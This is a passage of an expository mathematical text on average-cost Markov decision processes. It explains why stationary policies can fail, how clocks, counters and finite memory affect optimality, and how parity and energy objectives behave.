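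The expected trip length is misleading here because about a third of it comes from an event so rare that it never happens again. Parking in state k is worthwhile only if the agent keeps trying for much longer than 2ᵏ steps, so that it parks many times and the long stays affect the average. A block of 4ᵏ steps is long enough, because the agent makes more than 4ᵏ/3 trips in expectation and parks on about one in 2ᵏ of them.

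In this example the gain from using a clock is tiny. A stationary policy that parks in state 20 has an average cost about two ten-millionths above 1/3. Stationary policies do much worse in other problems. Mayr and Munday (2021), in *Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives*, cite a later example of Ross's in which even randomised stationary policies stay a fixed distance from the value.

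### The general construction

Ross used the idea of longer and longer blocks to prove a theorem about problems with bounded costs and finitely many actions per state, in which the agent can return to state 0 from any state in one step with certainty. He called these replacement problems, after the example of a machine that its owner can always replace with a new one. He first showed that deterministic stationary policies come arbitrarily close to the value when the agent starts in state 0. He then combined these policies into a single Markov policy that attains the value.

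1. For each k = 1, 2, 3, …, choose a deterministic stationary policy Rₖ whose average cost from state 0 is within 1/(2k) of the value.

2. For each of these policies, find a settling time. This is a number of steps after which the expected average cost under Rₖ, starting from state 0, remains within 1/k of the value.

3. Choose the length of block k. The block must be so long that the average since the beginning of the run stays within 1/k of the value, even if we assume the highest possible cost for every step before the block, for the return to state 0 after it, and for the whole settling time of the next policy.

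4. Follow R₁ for the first block, return to state 0, follow R₂ for the second block, return again, and so on.

The third step is always possible because the past and the next policy's settling time are both finite, and we can make the block as long as we like. Suppose that costs are at most 1, that 1,000 steps have already passed, and that the next policy needs 5,000 steps to settle. With one more step for the return to state 0, there are 6,001 steps at which we assume the maximum cost. If the block lasts about 594,000 steps, these make up 1% of the total, so they add at most 0.01 to the average.

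Throughout block k+1, the average cost so far stays within 1/k of the value. Before R₍ₖ₊₁₎ settles, this holds because block k is long enough to keep the average within that bound even in the worst case. Once R₍ₖ₊₁₎ has settled, the average over the current block is within 1/(k+1) of the value, so including the earlier steps still keeps the overall average within 1/k. The average cost therefore tends to the value as k grows.

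Each block must be long enough to allow for the next policy's settling time. Suppose block 1 lasts 1,000 steps and R₂ starts with a million steps at the maximum cost before its cost drops. The average would then rise almost to the maximum early in block 2, even if it fell close to the value by the end. If this happened in every block, the limsup of the average cost would be the maximum cost, even though the agent would do nearly as well as possible at the end of each block.

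The cost of the switch can also grow with k. In the climbing problem, let Rₖ be the policy that climbs to state k and settles there. If the agent returns to state 0 after each block, it must repeat k climbs before it reaches the low-cost stays in state k. With only k stays per block, it climbs about as often as it stays, and its average cost tends to 1/2. With k² stays, the share of steps spent climbing tends to 0, and so does the average cost. The policy that keeps climbing instead of returning to state 0 avoids the cost of repeated climbs.

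All switch dates are fixed before the run begins, so at each step the agent needs to know only the current state and the time, and it doesn't need to randomise. Ross's theorem therefore gives every replacement problem an optimal Markov policy that is deterministic at each step.

### Why the agent needs a way back

The construction relies on the return action at the start of every block because the settling time of Rₖ is calculated for an agent in state 0. Without the return, the agent would start the block wherever the previous policy had left it, and from there Rₖ might take far longer to settle or have a permanently higher average cost.

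The agent can return to state 0 even if no single action takes it there with certainty, as in Ross's parking example. After parking in state k or below, the agent can be in only 2k+1 states, and from each of them it returns to state 0 in at most 2ᵏ steps on average. The next block can be long enough to allow for this delay, and the delay itself does no harm because the agent incurs no cost while it is away from state 0.

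A guaranteed return to state 0 also removes the difference between liminf and limsup. Suppose a policy's average cost is low only at certain times, separated by long high-cost periods. The agent can follow the policy until one of the low points, return to state 0 and start again, using the same number of steps each time. If this cycle is long enough, the cost of returning adds almost nothing to the average, which converges to nearly the same low level. Ross concludes that in replacement problems the lowest achievable average cost is the same whether it is defined by the liminf or the limsup, and that his Markov policy attains it under both definitions.

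In the stopping problem, the construction fails at the first switch, because an agent that has stopped in state 1 can't go on to try state 2, however long the blocks are.

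## Why repeating the same risk for ever defeats stationary policies

In Ross's parking example, no stationary policy reaches the optimal value, but some come arbitrarily close. His later paper, *On the Nonexistence of ε-Optimal Randomized Stationary Policies* (1971), gives a problem in which every stationary policy, even a randomised one, has the highest possible average cost, while policies with a clock come arbitrarily close to the lowest. Mayr and Munday cite this example from his 1983 textbook, where it is Counterexample 1.3.

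The earlier example of work that risks permanent ruin has the same property, but there the agent can choose from infinitely many levels of risk, whereas in Ross's problem it never has more than two actions to choose from.

### Climb, gamble, descend

The agent starts at height 1. At height n it has two actions, and each costs 2.

- It can climb to height n+1.
- It can gamble. With probability rₙ it moves to a ruin state, where it stays for ever at a cost of 2 per step. Otherwise it starts to descend.

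The descent is free and takes n steps, during which the agent has no choices. It then begins a new round at height 1.

The risk rₙ is never zero, but it shrinks with height fast enough that the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite. The argument works for any such risks. We use rₙ = 1/(n+3)² to keep the arithmetic simple, so the risk is 1/16 at height 1, 1/25 at height 2 and 1/100 at height 7.

If the agent gambles at height n and survives, the round has n steps that cost 2 each (n − 1 climbs and the gamble), followed by n free steps. The round costs 2n over 2n steps, so gambling from higher up makes it longer and safer but leaves the average cost per step at 1.

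No policy can have an average cost below 1. The agent must incur the cost of a step up before it can take a step down at zero cost, so its total cost is never less than the number of steps taken.

### Every stationary policy leads to ruin

If the agent always gambles at height 7, each round carries a 1% chance of ruin. The probability of surviving k rounds is 0.99ᵏ, which tends to 0, so ruin is certain eventually, and every step after it costs 2. The average cost is therefore 2, the same as if the agent had climbed for ever without gambling.

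Choosing a greater height only delays this. At height 997 the risk is one in a million per round, so the agent lasts a million rounds on average. Each round has 1,994 steps, so the agent can expect about two billion steps at an average cost close to 1, but its long-run average cost is still 2.

A randomised stationary policy varies the height from round to round, but it has to use the same probabilities every time. Let qₙ be the probability that the agent gambles at height n in a given round, and q∞ the probability that it climbs for ever. The probability that it never completes the round is

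δ = q∞ + Σ qₙrₙ.

The probability δ is positive because q∞ and the qₙ add up to 1 and every rₙ is positive. It is the same in every round, so the agent completes k rounds with probability (1 − δ)ᵏ. With probability one, the agent eventually ends in ruin or climbs for ever, and its average cost is 2 in both cases.

For example, suppose the agent gambles with probability 1/(n+1) whenever it is at height n. It is certain to gamble eventually in each round, and the expected height of the gamble is infinite. But half of its gambles happen at height 1, and its risk is about 4.3% in every round.

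The lengthening blocks that solved Ross's replacement problems don't help here, because they combine better and better stationary policies, and in this problem all stationary policies are equally bad.

### Climbing higher each round

Now suppose the agent gambles at height 1 in the first round, height 2 in the second, and height k in the k-th. The probability that it survives the first k gambles is

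(1 − 1/4²)(1 − 1/5²) … (1 − 1/(k+3)²).

Each factor 1 − 1/m² equals (m−1)/m × (m+1)/m, so the product telescopes to 3/4 × (k+4)/(k+3), which tends to 3/4 as k grows. The agent therefore has a 3/4 chance of surviving infinitely many gambles, even though each one could ruin it.

If it survives, its average cost tends to 1. The average is exactly 1 at the end of each round and highest just after a gamble. The k-th gamble takes place at step k², when the total cost is k² + k, so the average is 1 + 1/k. After the hundredth gamble, at step 10,000, the average is 1.01, and it never exceeds that afterwards.

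With probability 1/4 the agent ends in ruin and its average cost is 2. The expected average cost is therefore

3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.25.

The agent can reduce its expected average cost further by skipping the riskiest gambles. If it first gambles at height h and goes one step higher in each later round, it survives for ever with probability (h+2)/(h+3), and its expected average cost is 1 + 1/(h+3).

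| Height of first gamble | Chance of surviving for ever | Expected average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 97 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 997 | 0.999 | 1.001 |

These costs get arbitrarily close to 1, so the value is 1, but no policy attains it. In the first round, every policy either gambles at some height, with a positive chance of ruin, or climbs for ever. Either way, the average cost is 2 with some probability p > 0. It is at least 1 otherwise, so the expected average cost is at least 1 + p.

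The agent in the last row of the table starts with the same one-in-a-million risk as the stationary policy that always gambles at height 997. Their expected costs are almost the same over the first million steps, which is only about 400 rounds. Over an infinite run, the agent's average cost is 1.001 and the stationary policy's is 2.

### Risks with a finite sum

The following table compares three patterns of risk. Always gambling at height 7 gives a constant risk of 1%. Gambling at height 8 in the first round, height 9 in the second, and so on gives a risk of 1/(n+10)² in round n. The middle column shows a hypothetical risk that also shrinks towards zero, but more slowly.

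| Rounds | Chance of survival, risk 1% | Chance of survival, risk 1/(n+10) | Chance of survival, risk 1/(n+10)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.091 | 0.917 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0099 | 0.910 |
| Infinitely many | 0 | 0 | 0.909 |

If the risk of ruin in round n is 1/(n+10)², the agent is more likely to be ruined in the first 100 rounds than in all later rounds combined. With a risk of 1/(n+10), the probability of surviving for ever is 0 even though the risk tends to zero.

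The outcome depends on whether the risks have a finite sum. The constant risks add up to 1 over 100 rounds and to 10 over 1,000, and their sum grows without limit. The sum of the risks 1/(n+10) also grows without limit, but more slowly. The risks 1/(n+10)² add up to only about 0.095 over infinitely many rounds.

The general result is the Borel–Cantelli lemma, which concerns an infinite list of events, each with some probability of happening. It has two parts.

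1. If the probabilities have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen.
2. If the probabilities have an infinite sum and the events are independent, then with probability one infinitely many of them happen.

The first part holds because the sum of the probabilities is the expected number of events that happen. If this expected number is finite, the actual number is finite with probability 1.

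We can apply the lemma to gambles by treating the outcome of every round as drawn independently in advance, including rounds that the agent won't live to see. The first draw that goes against the agent ruins it. If the risks have an infinite sum, infinitely many draws go against the agent with probability 1, so it is eventually ruined. The chance of surviving risks that add up to s is at most e⁻ˢ. For 1,000 rounds at 1% this bound is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045, and the actual chance is about 0.000043.

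If the sum of the risks is finite, then by the lemma only finitely many draws go against the agent, but one is enough to ruin it. We must also show that there may be none. The chance that at least one draw goes against the agent is at most the sum of the risks. For the risks 1/(n+10)², this sum is 0.095, so the agent survives with probability at least 0.905. If the sum is above 1, the bound is uninformative for the whole run, but the risks from some later round onwards must add up to less than 1. The agent has a positive chance of surviving those rounds, and also of surviving the finitely many rounds before them.

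### Climbing too slowly or too fast

By the sum test, the agent has to climb quickly enough that its risks have a finite sum. Suppose it gambles once at height 1, twice at height 2, three times at height 3 and so on. Its risk per round still tends to zero, but the n gambles at height n have a combined risk of about n/(n+3)². These combined risks add up to infinity, as the fractions 1/n do, so the agent's average cost is 2.

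Increasing the height very fast from round to round makes survival more likely but raises the average cost. If the height doubles each round (1, 2, 4, 8, …), each climb takes about half as many steps as the whole run before it, so a surviving agent's average cost returns to about 4/3 at the top of every climb. Increasing the height by only one step each round avoids this, because each new climb becomes a negligible share of the run so far.

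An agent may also need to repeat a gamble because success is rare. *No good Markov strategies for Büchi objectives in countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Hill in which the aim is to visit a goal infinitely often, rather than to minimise an average cost. At each turn the agent picks a positive integer i, then moves to the goal with probability 1/2ⁱ and to a permanent losing state with probability 1/3ⁱ. Unless it has lost, it picks again.

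If the agent picks each option once, the risks have a finite sum, but so do the chances of success, which add up to 1. By the first part of the lemma, the agent then visits the goal only finitely many times. The agent failed for the same reason in the parking example when it moved its parking state up on every trip.

Kiefer and colleagues solve this by picking option 1 twice, option 2 four times, and so on, with 2ⁱ picks of option i. As long as the agent doesn't lose, it visits the goal once per batch on average, so its expected number of visits over all batches is infinite. The risk of losing during batch i is at most (2/3)ⁱ, and these risks add up to at most 2. The agent has about an 11% chance of never losing, and if it never loses, it is certain to visit the goal infinitely often. Starting with option 10 instead raises the chance of never losing to about 95%.

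### What the policy has to remember

In Ross's problem, the agent needs to know how high to climb in the current round. The state doesn't contain this information, since every round starts at height 1. The agent could work it out by remembering the round number or the height of its last gamble.

Knowing the step number is also enough, because the length of each round is fixed in advance. The policy that gambles at height k in round k does so at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It can therefore follow the rule "gamble if the step number is a perfect square, and otherwise climb", which doesn't require randomising.

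All these kinds of memory involve a number that grows without bound. An agent with finite memory can't achieve the same result, even if it can randomise. Suppose its memory has a million possible settings. Whichever setting it starts a round in, it has a positive probability of never completing that round, for the same reason as under a stationary policy. The smallest of these million probabilities, δ, is also positive, so the agent completes k rounds with probability at most (1 − δ)ᵏ. This bound tends to 0 as k grows, so the agent's average cost is 2.

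With a counter that stops at 1,000, for example, the agent can gamble at heights 1 to 1,000 in turn, but then it has to stay at 1,000 or start again lower down. Every later round carries a risk of at least 1/1,003². With infinitely many memory settings, the probability of not completing a round can always be positive and still get arbitrarily close to zero. This is necessary for the agent's risks to have a finite sum.

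The same argument applies to a simpler example from Kiefer and colleagues, where the agent tries to return to a single state infinitely often. On each visit, it picks an option i, which fails permanently with probability 1/2ⁱ and otherwise brings the agent back. Every policy with finite memory succeeds with probability 0. If the agent instead picks option n+k on its n-th visit, its risks add up to 1/2ᵏ. With k = 10, it keeps returning for ever with probability above 99.9%.

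## How much memory is needed

In two of Ross's problems, a policy with a clock did better than any stationary policy. A clock is a very limited form of memory, because the agent knows only the step number and the current state, not the earlier states, actions or rewards. Whether remembering those would help depends on how we score the policy.

### Expected averages need only a clock

If the score is the expected average reward and the starting state is fixed, the agent gains nothing by remembering more than the current state and the time step. As mentioned earlier, for any policy there is a randomised Markov policy with the same state and action probabilities at every step. Tijms traces this result to a 1966 theorem by Derman and Strauch.

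We construct the Markov policy by averaging the original policy over histories. In state s at step n, the Markov policy chooses action a with the probability that the original policy chooses a at step n, given that the process is in state s at that step. If the process is never in state s at step n under the original policy, the Markov policy can choose any action there.

The proof is by induction. Both policies begin in the same state. Suppose that at step n they have the same probability of being in each state. By construction, they then have the same probability of each combination of state and action. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the two policies also have the same probability of being in each state at step n+1.

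For example, suppose an agent has a new machine and can run it fast or slowly each day. After a fast first day, the machine is worn with probability 0.8, and after a slow one, with probability 0.2. The agent tosses a fair coin on day 1 to choose the speed and uses the same speed on day 2.

On day 2 the machine is worn with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Given that it is worn, the agent ran it fast on day 1 with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The Markov policy therefore runs a worn machine fast with probability 0.8. By the same calculation, it runs a sound machine fast with probability 0.2.

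| Machine and speed on day 2 | Original policy | Markov policy |
|---|---|---|
| Worn, fast | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Worn, slow | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Sound, fast | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Sound, slow | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |

The original policy always uses the same speed on both days, while the Markov policy does so only 68% of the time. The expected reward on each day is still the same under both policies, because it depends only on the probabilities in the table. The two policies therefore have the same expected average after any number of steps, and the same liminf and limsup.

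The proof requires that the agent sees the state and that the transition probabilities don't change in response to its policy, so memory can still help against an opponent.

The Markov policy may have to randomise. In the earlier coin example, tossing a coin to choose between the doubling stream and the same stream with 0s and 1s swapped gave an expected average of 1/2. Choosing either stream without randomising gives only 1/3.

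### One policy for every starting state

The construction uses probabilities calculated for one starting state. Suppose the machine could also start second-hand, in which case the original policy runs it slowly on both days. To match this policy, the agent should run a worn machine fast on day 2 with probability 0.8 if it started new, and never if it started second-hand. A Markov policy can't do this because it has to use the same probability in both cases.

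The agent can avoid this conflict by also remembering where it started. A semi-Markov policy depends on the starting state, the current state and the time. Yu (2021) proves in *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies* that for every ε > 0, some randomised semi-Markov policy is ε-optimal from all starting states at once. If an optimal policy exists for each starting state, a single randomised semi-Markov policy is optimal for all of them.

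With countably many states, we can prove this by constructing a separate Markov policy for each starting state. With a continuum of states, these policies must also fit together so that all the probabilities are well defined. Earlier methods used a narrower class of policies and guaranteed near-optimality only from almost every starting state. Yu's wider class extends the guarantee to every starting state.

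In general, the agent needs both the starting state and randomisation. Feĭnberg's counterexample showed that randomised Markov policies are not always enough. Yu cites another counterexample, also with countably many states, finitely many actions and bounded costs, in which no non-randomised semi-Markov policy is ε-optimal from every starting state. Both problems have an optimal policy for each starting state.

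Yu also considers the average along each run. The corresponding theorem guarantees an ε-optimal policy for this criterion, but the policy may depend on the whole history.

### Goals that depend on the whole run

The Derman–Strauch construction preserves the probabilities at each step, but not those of whole runs. For example, suppose there is one state, with two actions that give rewards of 0 and 1. The agent tosses a fair coin to choose its first action, then repeats that action forever. Under the corresponding Markov policy, the agent tosses a fair coin at every step.

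Both policies have an expected average of 1/2, but each run averages either 0 or 1 under the original policy, whereas the average is 1/2 with probability one under the Markov policy. The probability of averaging at least 0.9 is therefore 1/2 under the original policy and 0 under the Markov policy, which matters if the goal is to maximise that probability. A Markov policy that always chooses the action with reward 1 does better in this problem, but in other problems the agent needs to remember more than the time.

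Mayr and Munday study MDPs with countably many states in which the agent maximises the probability that the liminf of the average reward along the run is at least 0. The value here is the highest probability that policies can attain or approach.

Studies of memory requirements compare ordinary finite memory with two kinds of counter. A step counter records the number of steps so far, as the clock of a Markov policy does, and a reward counter records the sum of all rewards so far. Both can grow without bound, but the agent can't choose what to store in them. A step counter therefore can't replace even one bit of ordinary memory, which the agent could use to record, for example, whether its last gamble succeeded.

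For this goal, the agent needs both counters to follow an ε-optimal policy, or an optimal policy where one exists. This holds whether each state has finitely or infinitely many possible successors, and randomising doesn't reduce the memory required.

An agent "needs" a clock only relative to the other kinds of memory that Mayr and Munday compare. It can't manage with a reward counter and finite memory, but it might manage with a full record of the run instead. No kind of infinite memory is the weakest.

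### Balancing two risks

To show that a clock isn't enough, Mayr and Munday construct a problem with a series of rounds, in which the agent has to match a random event it can no longer see. In a simplified version, the agent begins each round by gaining 0, 1 or 2 units at random. It then arrives in the same state whatever it gained, and chooses to give up 0, 1 or 2 units. Giving up more lowers the risk of permanent ruin, after which every reward is −1.

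| Units | Chance of receiving this credit in round n | Risk of ruin if the agent pays this amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/log n | 1/(n log n) |
| 1 | 1/log log n | 1/(n log n log log n) |
| 2 | the remaining probability | 0 |

The unit grows so fast that one unit in any round outweighs all the rewards of earlier rounds. If the agent gives up more reward than it has just received, its average reward falls below −1, and if it gives up less, it takes a greater risk of ruin than necessary.

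An agent that always gives back exactly the reward it received can fail only through ruin. Its risks of ruin in each round have a finite sum, so it has a positive chance of surviving forever. It can bring this chance arbitrarily close to 1 by skipping enough early rounds, so the value is 1.

Now suppose the agent can't tell a credit of 0 from a credit of 1. The following table shows why either payment leads to failure.

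| Credit | Payment | What can go wrong | Chance in round n | Sum over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ruin | 1/(n (log n)²) | finite |
| 1 | 1 | ruin | 1/(n log n (log log n)²) | finite |
| 1 | 0 | ruin | 1/(n log n log log n) | infinite |
| 0 | 1 | overpayment | 1/log n | infinite |

If the agent pays 0 in both cases, it is certain to be ruined eventually. If it pays 1 in both cases, it overpays infinitely often, so the liminf of its average is below 0. Choosing at random doesn't help, because in every round the agent makes one of the two payments with probability at least 1/2. Its chance of an error is therefore at least half the smaller of the two chances in the last rows, and these halves still sum to infinity.

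These errors can take an extremely long time to appear. For an agent that always pays 0, the chances in the third row add up to only about 0.73 between round one million and round 10¹⁰⁰.

An agent can work out the credit from a reward counter, because the latest credit outweighs everything before it, but not from a clock, because every round takes the same number of steps. In the simplified version, three states of ordinary memory would also be enough. In the full construction, the number of possible credits grows slowly without bound, so an agent with finite memory must eventually confuse two of them. Any policy with a clock and finite memory achieves the goal with probability 0. Even a memory that grows over time fails if it grows more slowly than the number of credits.

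A variant of the construction shows that the agent also needs a clock. Here the random event determines how many steps pass before the agent chooses the size of a loss, which it later recovers. A larger loss again carries a lower risk of ruin, but a loss that is negligible per step after a long delay can bring the average below −1 after a short one. The reward counter has the same value in both cases, so the agent can't use it to determine how large a loss is safe. If a coin toss at the start decides which of the two constructions the agent faces, we get a single problem that requires both the clock and the reward counter.

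The same reasoning applies when an optimal policy exists. Mayr and Munday replace ruin with a restart, which briefly pushes the average below −1 and then sends the agent to a fresh copy of the problem. In each copy the agent can keep the probability of another restart at or below 1/2, so the probability of at least i restarts is at most 1/2ⁱ. The agent therefore restarts only finitely often with probability one, and achieves the goal. With finite memory and only one of the counters, its probability of success can still be 0.

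The argument that a clock isn't enough uses unbounded rewards. If we replace a reward of one million with a million rewards of 1, the round becomes much longer, so an overpayment has less effect on the average. Mayr and Munday note that this part of their result does not obviously extend to bounded rewards. The argument that a reward counter isn't enough also works for bounded rewards, even if the only rewards are −1, 0 and 1 and each state has at most two possible successors.

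### Why two counters are enough

For the converse, Mayr and Munday add the step number and the total reward to the state, so the state determines the running average, which is the total divided by the number of steps. They then define a new problem in which the reward at each step is the current running average. The original goal becomes that the liminf of these single-step rewards is at least 0.

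A run achieves this goal if, for each of the levels −1, −1/2, −1/4, and so on, its rewards eventually stay above that level. "Eventually" sets no time limit, so the proof adds a deadline for each level. We take a nearly optimal policy and choose each deadline late enough that few successful runs miss it. For example, we can choose the deadlines so that the probabilities of missing them are at most 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025, and so on. The probability that a run succeeds and meets every deadline is then at most 0.02 lower than the policy's probability of success.

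The agent now has the simpler goal of never receiving a reward below a given level after that level's deadline. The state includes the time and the current average, so the agent can avoid violations without knowing how it reached that state. The step number always increases, so no state can occur twice, and we can allow a small error in each state while keeping the sum of the errors as small as we like. This gives a nearly optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary in the enlarged problem. In the original problem, the same policy uses a step counter and a reward counter.

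### Single rewards and running totals

Mayr and Munday also ask how much memory the agent needs if the liminf of the individual rewards (point payoff) or of their running total (total payoff) must be at least 0. For each objective, optimal policies, where they exist, need the same amount of memory as ε-optimal ones.

| Liminf that must be at least 0 | Finitely many successors per state | Infinitely many successors allowed |
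|---|---|---|
| Single rewards (point payoff) | no memory | step counter |
| Running total (total payoff) | reward counter | both counters |
| Running average (mean payoff) | both counters | both counters |

For point payoff with finitely many successors, the agent can use its distance from the starting state as a rough clock. Only finitely many states lie within any given distance, so the agent either keeps returning to some state or moves further and further away. If it keeps returning to a state from which it can't be sure of avoiding negative rewards, it is certain to receive infinitely many rewards below some fixed negative level. A successful run must therefore keep moving further away unless it reaches a region where the agent can be sure of avoiding negative rewards.

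With infinitely many successors, it may be impossible to infer the time from the distance. Suppose the agent repeatedly picks an option i from a central state. With probability 1/2ⁱ it loses 1 unit and then gets it back, and otherwise it receives 0. It then returns to the central state. If it always picks the same option, it has infinitely many losses. If it picks options 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, the probabilities of a loss have a finite sum, so with probability one it has only finitely many losses. A reward counter doesn't help because the total is always 0 in the central state.

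Adding the running total to the state turns a total-payoff problem into a point-payoff problem. The agent therefore needs a reward counter, plus a clock if states can have infinitely many successors.

Mayr and Munday (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs*, used related methods to answer two questions that Sudderth had raised in 2020 about the expected limsup and expected liminf of the individual rewards. For the limsup, Sudderth had shown that if an optimal policy exists, there is a deterministic Markov one, and Mayr and Munday showed that there is also a randomised stationary one. For the liminf, they showed that if an optimal policy exists, there is a deterministic Markov one, which Sudderth had proved only for problems where the agent has a choice in finitely many states.

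The one-state MDP where action k gives reward 1 − 1/k shows why the limsup and liminf cases differ. An agent that picks action k with probability 1/2ᵏ at every step almost surely uses every action infinitely often, so the limsup of its rewards is 1, the highest possible. But it also keeps receiving reward 0 from action 1, so the liminf is 0. With a clock, the agent can pick action n at step n, which makes both the limsup and the liminf 1.

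Both scores are calculated run by run, so, as in the earlier coin example, the expected rewards at each step don't determine them.

### Visiting a goal infinitely often

Hill asked in 1979 whether a clock is always enough for near-optimal play when the aim is to visit a set of goal states infinitely often. He proved that a clock is enough if the agent has a choice in only finitely many states, as in his example with the batches of gambles. Kiefer and colleagues show that it isn't enough in general by constructing a problem with at most two successors per state in which the value is 1 but every Markov policy succeeds with probability 0.

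In one problem, the agent passes a sequence of trees and enters the n-th with probability 1/n. Inside a tree, it can look for goal states but may pass through risky states on the way, each with a probability 1/(n²+1) of causing permanent failure. An agent that always looks for goal states is certain to fail eventually, while one that never looks is safe but never visits a goal.

One bit of memory, which the agent resets before each tree, is enough to balance these aims and bring the probability of success arbitrarily close to 1. The agent can tell the time from the state in this problem, but in general it needs a clock as well as one bit for near-optimal play. If an optimal policy exists, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, so the agent needs no memory. It may need memory to get close to the optimal value when no policy attains it.

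The Derman–Strauch theorem still applies to this problem. If we convert a successful one-bit policy into a Markov policy, the new policy has the same small probability of permanent failure and the same infinite expected number of visits to goal states. But with probability one it makes only finitely many visits, and the expectation is infinite only because rare runs contain enormous numbers of them.

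## Finite problems in which a second goal or an unusual average removes the optimum

The earlier problems without an optimal stationary policy had infinitely many states or actions. If both are finite and the agent maximises one ordinary average, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. This guarantee can fail for other objectives, even in problems with two or three states and at most two actions per state.

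### A duty to keep visiting a state

Suppose there are two states, a and b. In a, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or go to b for a reward of 0. From b it can only return to a, also for a reward of 0. The agent aims to maximize its average reward, but it must also visit b infinitely often.

An agent that visits b after every k rewarded steps averages k/(k+2). This is 0.80 for k = 8 and 0.98 for k = 98, and a larger k always gives a higher average. An agent that never visits b averages 1 but fails the requirement to visit b.

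The agent can average 1 and still meet the duty if the gaps between visits keep growing. Suppose it takes 1 rewarded step before the first visit, 2 before the second, 4 before the third, and so on. It then visits b infinitely often, and its average tends to 1. In the first million steps it makes 19 visits and loses 38 units of reward, so its average is 0.99996. The average also tends to 1 if each gap is only one step longer than the last. In that case, the agent makes 1,411 visits in the first million steps and averages 0.997.

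If a policy averages 1, the steps that the agent spends in b must have density zero, meaning their share of the first n steps tends to zero as n grows.

Under a stationary policy, visits to b can't become rarer over time. If the agent leaves a with probability p at each step, its average reward is (1−p)/(1+p), or about 0.98 for p = 0.01. This approaches 1 as p shrinks, but at p = 0 the agent never visits b. A clock is enough to attain 1, because the agent can schedule increasingly rare visits in advance.

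*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) uses a nearly identical example to show that finite memory is not enough. If an agent with finite memory that doesn't randomise stays in a for too long, it repeats an earlier memory state and then stays for ever. If it keeps returning to b, the gaps between its visits therefore have some maximum length m, and it averages at most m/(m+2). Randomising doesn't help, because the agent and its memory then form a system with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and such a system spends a positive share of its time in b if it keeps returning there.

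More generally, *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (2009) proves for a class of games that if a player has an optimal strategy with finite memory, the player also has one with no memory. Optimal strategies for problems like this one therefore need either no memory or unlimited memory.

### Parity conditions

Computer scientists call this kind of goal a mean-payoff Büchi objective. Mean payoff is their term for average reward, and a Büchi condition requires infinitely many visits to a given set of states. A parity condition, which is more general, gives each state a whole-number priority and requires the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often to be even. If b has priority 0 and a has priority 1, the agent must visit b infinitely often. If the priorities are 1 and 2 instead, the agent may visit the priority-1 states only finitely often. Engineers use parity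 conditions to express requirements on endless runs, such as that a system must answer every request.

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński studied combined parity and average-reward objectives in *Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (2005). Optimal play may need infinite memory, but *Energy Parity Games* (2010) notes that it can be decomposed into several stationary policies. For a single player without random transitions, Bouyer and colleagues construct optimal play in rounds. In round i, the agent goes to a state with the required priority and then follows an average-optimal stationary policy for i steps. The detour has bounded length, so its share of the round tends to zero as i grows.

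*Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) extends the idea to problems with random transitions. It considers regions where the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. If the smallest priority in such a region is even, the agent can meet the parity condition there with probability one and still achieve the best average the region allows. The remaining task is to maximise the probability of reaching a region where both goals are attainable, which is a standard problem with a stationary solution.

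The agent needs unlimited memory only when it must attain the best average exactly. Chatterjee and Doyen note that finite memory is enough if the average must be strictly above a given number, rather than at least that number. In the two-state example, the agent can average more than 0.97 by visiting b after every 98 paid steps.

Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, prove that if the average must be strictly above a threshold, some randomised stationary policy maximises the probability of meeting both goals. A deterministic policy may need a number of memory settings that grows exponentially with the size of the problem's description. In the two-state example, a deterministic agent that has to average more than 0.999 with regular visits must take at least 1,999 rewarded steps between them. For 0.9999 the number is 19,999,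 and each extra 9 in the threshold multiplies it by about ten. A randomising agent only has to leave state a with a smaller probability.

Dantam and Mayr call the "at least" case pathological. Their example is a run with a penalty of 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … and a reward of 0 at all other steps. The run's average reward tends to 0, so it satisfies the requirement of averaging at least 0, although its total penalty is infinite.

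### Limits on a running total

An energy condition rules out such runs by requiring that the running total of rewards, plus some finite starting credit, never fall below zero. The penalties at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … would eventually use up any credit, however rare they become. Chatterjee and Doyen show that finite memory is enough to combine an energy condition with a parity condition. The number of memory settings is at most twice the number of states times the largest reward or penalty.

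If the energy condition applies to one quantity and the average to another, the agent may again need unlimited memory. An example in *Energy mean-payoff games* (2019) works like a machine with a battery. Suppose each charging step adds one unit to the battery and costs 1, each working step uses one unit and earns 1, and each switch between the two modes takes a step and costs 1. The battery starts empty and can't go below zero, and the agent wants an average profit of at least 0.

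If the agent always charges for Z steps and then works for Z steps, it loses 2 in every round of 2Z + 2 steps, so its average is −1/(Z+1). It can reach 0 only by making the rounds longer and longer. Suppose Z is 1 in the first round, 2 in the second, and so on. In round Z, the agent's total profit is lowest just before it starts to work, when it has lost 3Z − 1 since the first round began. By then it has taken more than Z² steps, so its average loss at that point is about 0.03 in round 100 and 0.003 in round 1,000, and it tends to 0. The policy also needs a battery of unlimited capacity, because the agent stores Z units in round Z.

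### Two averages at once

An agent may also have several averages to balance, such as a computer system's performance and its power consumption. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two ways of setting targets for them. The first requires each expected average to reach its target, and the second maximises the probability that a single run reaches all the targets.

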